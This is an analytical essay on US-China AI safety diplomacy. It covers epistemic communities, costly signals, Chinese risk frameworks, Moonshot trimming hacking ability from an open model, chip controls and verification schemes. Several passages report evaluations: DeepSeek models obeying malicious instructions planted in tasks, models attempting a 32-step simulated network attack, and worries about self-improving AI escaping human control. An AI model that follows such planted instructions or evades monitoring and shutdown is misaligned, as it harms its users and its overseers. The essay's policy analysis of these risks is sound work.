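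In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Lyndon Johnson that missile defences made the world safer. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued that if one country builds a missile defence, its rival will build more missiles to get through it. As long as a warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the attacker can keep ahead, and both countries end up with more weapons and no more protection. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side only two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

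The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how the argument spread in a 1992 article. American strategists and scientists developed it at universities and the RAND Corporation, and some of them or their allies then took jobs in the Kennedy administration. Soviet scientists heard it at meetings such as Pugwash. Adler called the American group an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree on how a problem works, what counts as evidence about it and what policy should achieve.

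Some evidence supports the last step, in which the scientists influenced the Kremlin. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence to sceptical Soviet colleagues. In a secret letter in July 1967, the physicist Andrei Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership to accept the American proposal for limits. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) draws on Soviet archives and interviews to argue that contacts between scientists helped change minds in Moscow.

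Other historians give more weight to power. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate voted to keep funding an American missile defense system. Three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to talk. The Soviet system around Moscow worked poorly, so the Soviet Union had reason to fear a race against better American technology. It was also catching up in long-range missiles, which made a freeze more attractive.

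Both explanations can be right. Fear of American technology explains why Soviet leaders wanted some kind of limit, but it explains less well why they came to favor limiting a purely defensive weapon. The scientists' argument probably helped persuade them. Later governments did not have to accept that argument, however, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

Scientists who warn about losing control of AI are in a weaker position in one respect than Adler's experts, who won over their own government before they influenced the rival's. The American president has called the danger a hoax. The scientists may have better access in Beijing. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly that July that self-improving AI could escape control, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Hinton also discussed AI safety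 privately with Chinese officials that month.

The argument about missile defence was also easier to check. Officials could estimate what an interceptor and a warhead would cost, and each side could count the other's launchers. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance of losing control of AI. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not yet a suitable model for AI, partly because negotiators lack the data. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines.

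Pugwash has since taken up AI. The *Rome Declaration*, a 2026 statement on AI and nuclear weapons published by British Pugwash, opposes fully automated self-improvement by AI unless people can monitor the system and stop it.

### Who the experts speak for

Critics of these dialogues point out that the participants are self-selected. People who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to spend three days in Venice discussing it, so a unanimous statement is no evidence of what most researchers think. The group is also small. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum signed the Venice statement, contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus and was joint first author of the paper on what rivals could share. Brian Tse of Concordia AI helped write the paper on public goods, contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus and sat on the steering committee for the 2026 edition.

 

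Supporters reply that Pugwash was self-selected too, and that an argument doesn't have to be typical to spread, but needs people who understand it and can reach officials. The survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues also suggests that worry about extinction extends well beyond the regular participants.

A second objection is that Chinese experts are not independent of the state. Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry, CAICT belongs to a ministry, and professors at state universities know roughly what they may say to foreigners. An American sceptic might suspect that Beijing lets these experts warn about superintelligence because a slowdown would help China catch up.

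The Chinese experts' closeness to the state also makes them worth talking to, because an academic with no official contacts could not carry ideas to decision-makers. Participants on the other side also vary in their independence, and have included employees of AI companies and former Pentagon officials. Chinese scientists' statements are most informative when they go further than their government's position, as when Yao, Zhang and Zeng called for a ban on developing superintelligence, though Beijing may still have found it useful to let them speak.

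The objection that scientists cannot bind officials is correct. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that an official dialogue matters because people in China need a "green light from the top" before they can engage. On this view, Xi's permission reaches the people below him more reliably than their ideas reach him.

Experts can have a text ready when officials want one. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting two years before Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for it, and in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues recommended a common definition of an AI incident. The two governments still have not published a definition. If they do, comparing its wording with the experts' earlier drafts would be a better test of the experts' influence than participants' recollections.

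## Whether each side believes the other: safety institutions and conduct

In September 2026, Trump and China's foreign ministry both rejected American calls to slow AI down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an essay from an American think tank on technology competition, noted the apparent paradox of an American president siding with Beijing on this. Yet critics in both countries still suspect that the other side talks about safety to get ahead.

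### Two suspicions

American critics of Chinese safety talk argue roughly as follows.

1. The United States is ahead in advanced AI.
2. A slowdown would cost the leader more than the follower.
3. Beijing would not hold back its own companies.
4. So Chinese speakers warn about catastrophe mainly to slow the United States down.

The second premise depends on the third. If both countries stopped for a year and kept their word, the American lead would be about as long afterwards as before. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models in April. China could close that gap only if it kept working while the United States stopped.

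Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence against the suspicion that it mainly wants to slow the United States. Amodei's September essay called for both a slowdown and chip limits. A government with that aim could have welcomed the slowdown and rejected the chip limits. The foreign ministry instead condemned "fearmongering", and according to Trump, China also wanted to leave AI as it was. The suspicion may still be right about some Chinese speakers, but it doesn't fit the government's conduct that month well.

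The Chinese argument has a similar structure.

1. Prominent Americans who warn about AI also want to keep advanced chips from China.
2. Chip limits protect the American lead whether or not AI is dangerous.
3. Washington accepts no similar limits on American companies.
4. So Americans talk about safety mainly to justify containing China.

Amodei's essay fits the first premise closely. He warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to keep powerful chips out of China, act against smugglers and stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad.

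But someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe and trusted the American government more than the Chinese one would ask for the same things. Amodei's request for chip limits is therefore poor evidence about his motives.

The third premise has at least one exception. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic, an American company, lost customers as a result. But Americans could still use the models, so a Chinese critic could see the block as further containment of China.

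### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener can still learn from such messages, but learns less as the two parties' interests diverge. A driver who waves another car across a narrow bridge is believable because neither driver wants to crash. Poker players have opposing interests, so they have no reason to believe an opponent who announces a strong hand.

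Chinese and American leaders both lose if a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen, so each side has some reason to believe even a speech by the other about that danger. They have much less reason to believe a speech about how fast to build AI, because each country would gain if the other slowed down and it did not.

A costly signal works where talk fails, provided that sending it would hurt a government that breaks its promises more than one that keeps them. Suppose either kind of government would gain 10 points if its rival believed it. A government that keeps its promises would lose 4 points by admitting inspectors, because they would learn some of its secrets. One that breaks its promises would lose 15, because the inspectors would catch it. Only the first would let them in. Both would make a speech, since neither would lose anything by it, so a speech wouldn't help the rival tell them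 apart.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A government can sink costs by spending something it can't get back, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. A published safety threshold ties a company's hands a little, because journalists will notice if the company ignores it. An act is a weaker signal if the party had another good reason for it, such as a law or a customer's demand.

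### What China's safety institutions can do

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared just before the Paris summit of February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as apparently the Chinese government's equivalent of other countries' safety institutes. Its Chinese name, which means "network", is more accurate. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that it is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua University, where many of its leading staff also work.

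| Body | Who stands behind it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Existing universities and institutes, with Tsinghua as the hub | Represents Chinese experts abroad |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | Builds models, tests them for extreme risks |
| Concordia AI | A self-described independent social enterprise | Monitors risks, writes frameworks with developers |
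| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi | Beijing's city government | Research on alignment and ethics |
| CAICT | The industry ministry | Benchmarks, research reports |
| TC260 and CNCERT-CC | The internet regulator | Standards, computer emergency response |

The regulator can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but it developed that power to control content. The other bodies mostly advise. SCSP judged that the Chinese experts who worry about extreme risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Industrial officials want adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with threats to political stability, such as faked videos of senior leaders.

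The evidence from the state's own tests is mixed. CAICT's safety benchmark once covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only how often models made things up, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Testers at a major state-affiliated think tank later found that most of the coding models they examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Publishing that result slightly hurt the image of Chinese products. The think tank also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered such a loss unlikely in the near term.

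### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It has red lines, and also yellow lines that give early warning when a model is approaching a red line. The laboratory's *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had proposed yellow lines as an extension of American company policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow lines would need only basic testing.

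Analysts classify a model by asking where people will use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and what it can do. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, adapted this scheme to open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth question, how well society could absorb the harm.

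| Zone | What a developer should normally do | What changes for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Even altered versions must be acceptably safe |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and get authorisation | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Restrict development and use | Suspend the release; once the weights are out, nobody can recall them |

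Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. If it runs only on the company's computers, staff can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. If people can download it, an attacker can undo its safety training with a few harmful training examples, and can get the model itself to write them. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower warning line for open-weight models.

The document praises Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example. The company first let selected security firms test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A company loses sales and attention when it delays a release, so this is a better signal of commitment to safety than the framework itself. However, Z.ai helped write the document.

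The framework's treatment of loss of control is less convincing. Tse and colleagues exclude it from the risks they analyse for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But they also stress that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model after release, and those are two of the things it would most want to do if an agent misbehaved.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model crossed a red line in the laboratory's first round of tests. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for their ability to persuade people. The laboratory also builds models, so it has an interest in the results. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026 under the same title. By August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting that its risk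 indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An organisation that existed only to reassure foreigners would be unlikely to report this.

### Company promises, and a comparison of practice

The 17 Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments of December 2024 promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study frontier risks. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance coordinated the pledge. CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* traces the alliance to a group of institutions led by the state planning agency in 2017. Signing therefore also pleased officials, so a company's signature is weak evidence of what its managers believe.

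Sixteen companies had made a stricter promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them.

There is little public evidence on whether the 17 have kept their promises. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but does not publish the results. That may fulfill a promise to test, but outsiders cannot verify it. SCSP also says that Chinese developers' most pressing worry is usually breaching the content rules, which can endanger their business much sooner than a catastrophe could.

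The Future of Life Institute, the American group behind the superintelligence statement, compared American and Chinese companies in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Eight experts used public documents and answers to a questionnaire to grade eight companies on 35 indicators, covering subjects such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D minus.

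The gap between the best three companies and the rest was much larger than the gap between Meta and DeepSeek, so nationality explains only part of the result. The method also favours companies that publish a lot in English. A Chinese company may get no credit for test results it gives to a regulator, and an American company can score well for a policy it has not yet had to follow. The institute also has its own position, since it wants a ban on superintelligence. The grades are a year old, so they predate the staged release of GLM-5.3 and the most interesting Chinese decision so far.

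### Moonshot trims its model

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, announced in October 2026 that it had removed cyberattack material from the training text of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model solved 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the cuts. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

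After the cuts, the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. It still solved 81 per cent, far more than the 33.3 per cent solved by K3, the model it replaced. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Moonshot's figure for DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 per cent. The cuts therefore left K3.1 Pro a few points behind V4.1-Flash at hacking, when it would otherwise have been ahead.

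The decision is a better signal than a pledge, but Moonshot gave up little by making it. The company lost the chance to boast about a record. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so it lost little that most customers pay for. Moonshot also had other reasons to be careful. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. The US government was also accusing the company of using banned chips.

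Tse and colleagues rate filtering training data as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because a user can't reactivate a skill the model never learned. But a determined attacker could still give the model hacking manuals to read while it works.

Moonshot published the weights in early November, so anyone with enough computing power can test how well the released model hacks, but outsiders cannot test the uncut version. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's explanation frank but noted that it came in a launch post, without a technical report. An American security official would also ask who else has a copy of the uncut version, and whether Moonshot could refuse a Chinese intelligence agency that wanted one.

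China's wider policy on open models is unsettled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's July speech called for both open source and "security and controllability". RANE reported the same month that Chinese officials had discussed export licences for advanced models with companies. A rule that stopped Chinese companies from giving away their most dangerous models would reduce Beijing's influence abroad, so it would be a much stronger signal than any speech about human control.

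### American testing and American publications

CAISI is the American government's main contact for companies that want their models tested, but it has no power to stop a release. It also assesses what it calls "adversary AI systems" and has tested a series of Chinese models.

| Model | When CAISI tested it | A main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models | Autumn 2025 | The most secure was 12 times likelier than American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its tasks |
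| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with Britain's institute | Well below the best American models at hacking, with safeguards that did not prevent attempts |

The first of these evaluations shows how a useful test can damage trust. A model that obeys instructions hidden in a web page or an email also endangers its Chinese users, and DeepSeek's engineers could have learned from the result. But Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that CAISI also compared prices and counted how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presenting the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and a Chinese official could reasonably read the evaluation as an advertisement for American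 models.

The Kimi K3 evaluation was more technical, and a Chinese specialist would find less to object to in it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In the other, it attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

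K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. If that rate held, an attacker who ran it 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company might notice long before the twentieth attempt. The American and British institutes also disclosed their own side's capabilities to China's government by publicly reporting that the best models finished the same attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

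The leading American companies publish more about their models than most Chinese companies do, including test results and policies on when they would hold a model back. Some of this disclosure is compulsory, because California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The policies can be weaker than they sound. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's policy, which says Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk. That condition would not be met if a rival's model could already enable the same catastrophe.

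Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier has the same weakness, as does Tse and colleagues' advice to measure how much risk a release adds to what is already available. Each standard is reasonable for one company, but if a less careful company releases a more dangerous model, the limit rises for everyone else. A fixed limit, such as one on how often a model can complete that 32-step attack, would not change with other companies' releases.

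Neither country has done much to show, through costly signals, that it means what it says about AI risk. Critics can check the American companies' conduct against their disclosures, and the Chinese companies have begun to delay or scale back releases. Both governments have mostly restricted what foreigners can get.

### Chips and copying

A chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used such centres abroad to run American chips they could not import. Amodei had called for action against this remote access in an essay two months earlier. There is no evidence that the essay caused the rule, but a Chinese official who already thought that talk of AI safety led to containment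 of China would have noticed that one followed the other.

Defenders of chip controls argue that the controls do not depend on trust. Even if Americans can't tell whether a Chinese company will be careful, limiting its computing power reduces the danger. But the controls give a company little reason to be careful. They apply because the customer is Chinese, so Moonshot would need the same licence whether or not it had trimmed its model.

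American policy has also changed direction. According to Fudan University, Reuters reported during the Beijing summit in May that the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. A Chinese official who heard of looser export controls at one summit and tighter ones at another could conclude that the controls are meant for bargaining rather than safety.

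The dispute over copying, by contrast, makes Americans doubt the Chinese. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. The Decoder thought K3's poor hacking results supported the distillation charge. A model trained on a cautious model's answers might indeed learn to code but learn little about attacks. But three months later Moonshot had a version that solved 90.5 per cent of its hacking tasks, so the company had evidently found another way to teach the skill.

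The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. It also described China's release of open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and compared this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment. If the finding about copying is right, Americans have less reason to be suspicious of Chinese safety talk. A slowdown in the United States would also slow China, which could catch up more easily than it could pull ahead.

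One annex to the committee's report concerns Zhipu and the cyber force of the Chinese military. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed the Seoul commitments and helped write the rules for open-weight models. American readers of the annex will find it hard to take those rules at face value. Military ties are compatible with a commitment to safety, since an army has its own reasons to want models that behave predictably. But Washington still faces an awkward choice, because Congress regards the Chinese developer with the longest public record on safety as a military risk.

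Accusations of copying also hinder safety testing. Researchers test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it many thousands of questions and saving the answers, and a company can copy a model the same way, which is called distillation. An American company watching for distillation might therefore cut off a Chinese safety laboratory's access to its models.

### What verification would take

Verification would let each government rely less on guesses about the other's motives. Open-weight models are an easy place to start, because neither side would have to reveal anything secret. American and Chinese testers could agree on a test, run it separately on the published weights of K3.1 Pro and an American open model, and compare the scores. If the scores matched, each side would know that the other had tested those models honestly.

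This would not work for the closed models that most leading American companies sell, or for models still in training. Releasing models openly, as China does, makes them harder to control but easier to inspect. American officials who wanted to check a Chinese company's unreleased work would have to offer something similar in return, probably supervised access to an American company's models.

Checking a promise about training is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each AI chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training, and that the company keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the snapshots and repeat short pieces of the training to see whether they matched the record.

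The inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the chips. Suppose a company secretly used 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden run, and inspecting any one of those chips would reveal it. A sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, whether the company had a hundred thousand chips or a million.

But the sample is useful only if the inspectors know about all the chips, and the chip controls give Chinese companies reasons to hide some of them. A company with smuggled chips could not declare them without admitting to the smuggling, and one that rents chips abroad might not want the US government to know where. An agreement on inspection would probably need an amnesty for chips that companies had already acquired. American officials who have spent years trying to stop the smuggling would strongly dislike that.

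Both governments would also need people who could do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". CAISI has the skills to test models but no power to enter an American company's data centre. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* suggests that the best Chinese counterpart is the industry ministry on industry standards and the foreign ministry on international rules. American inspectors would probably also need consent from the security ministry, whose minister regards advanced American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure.
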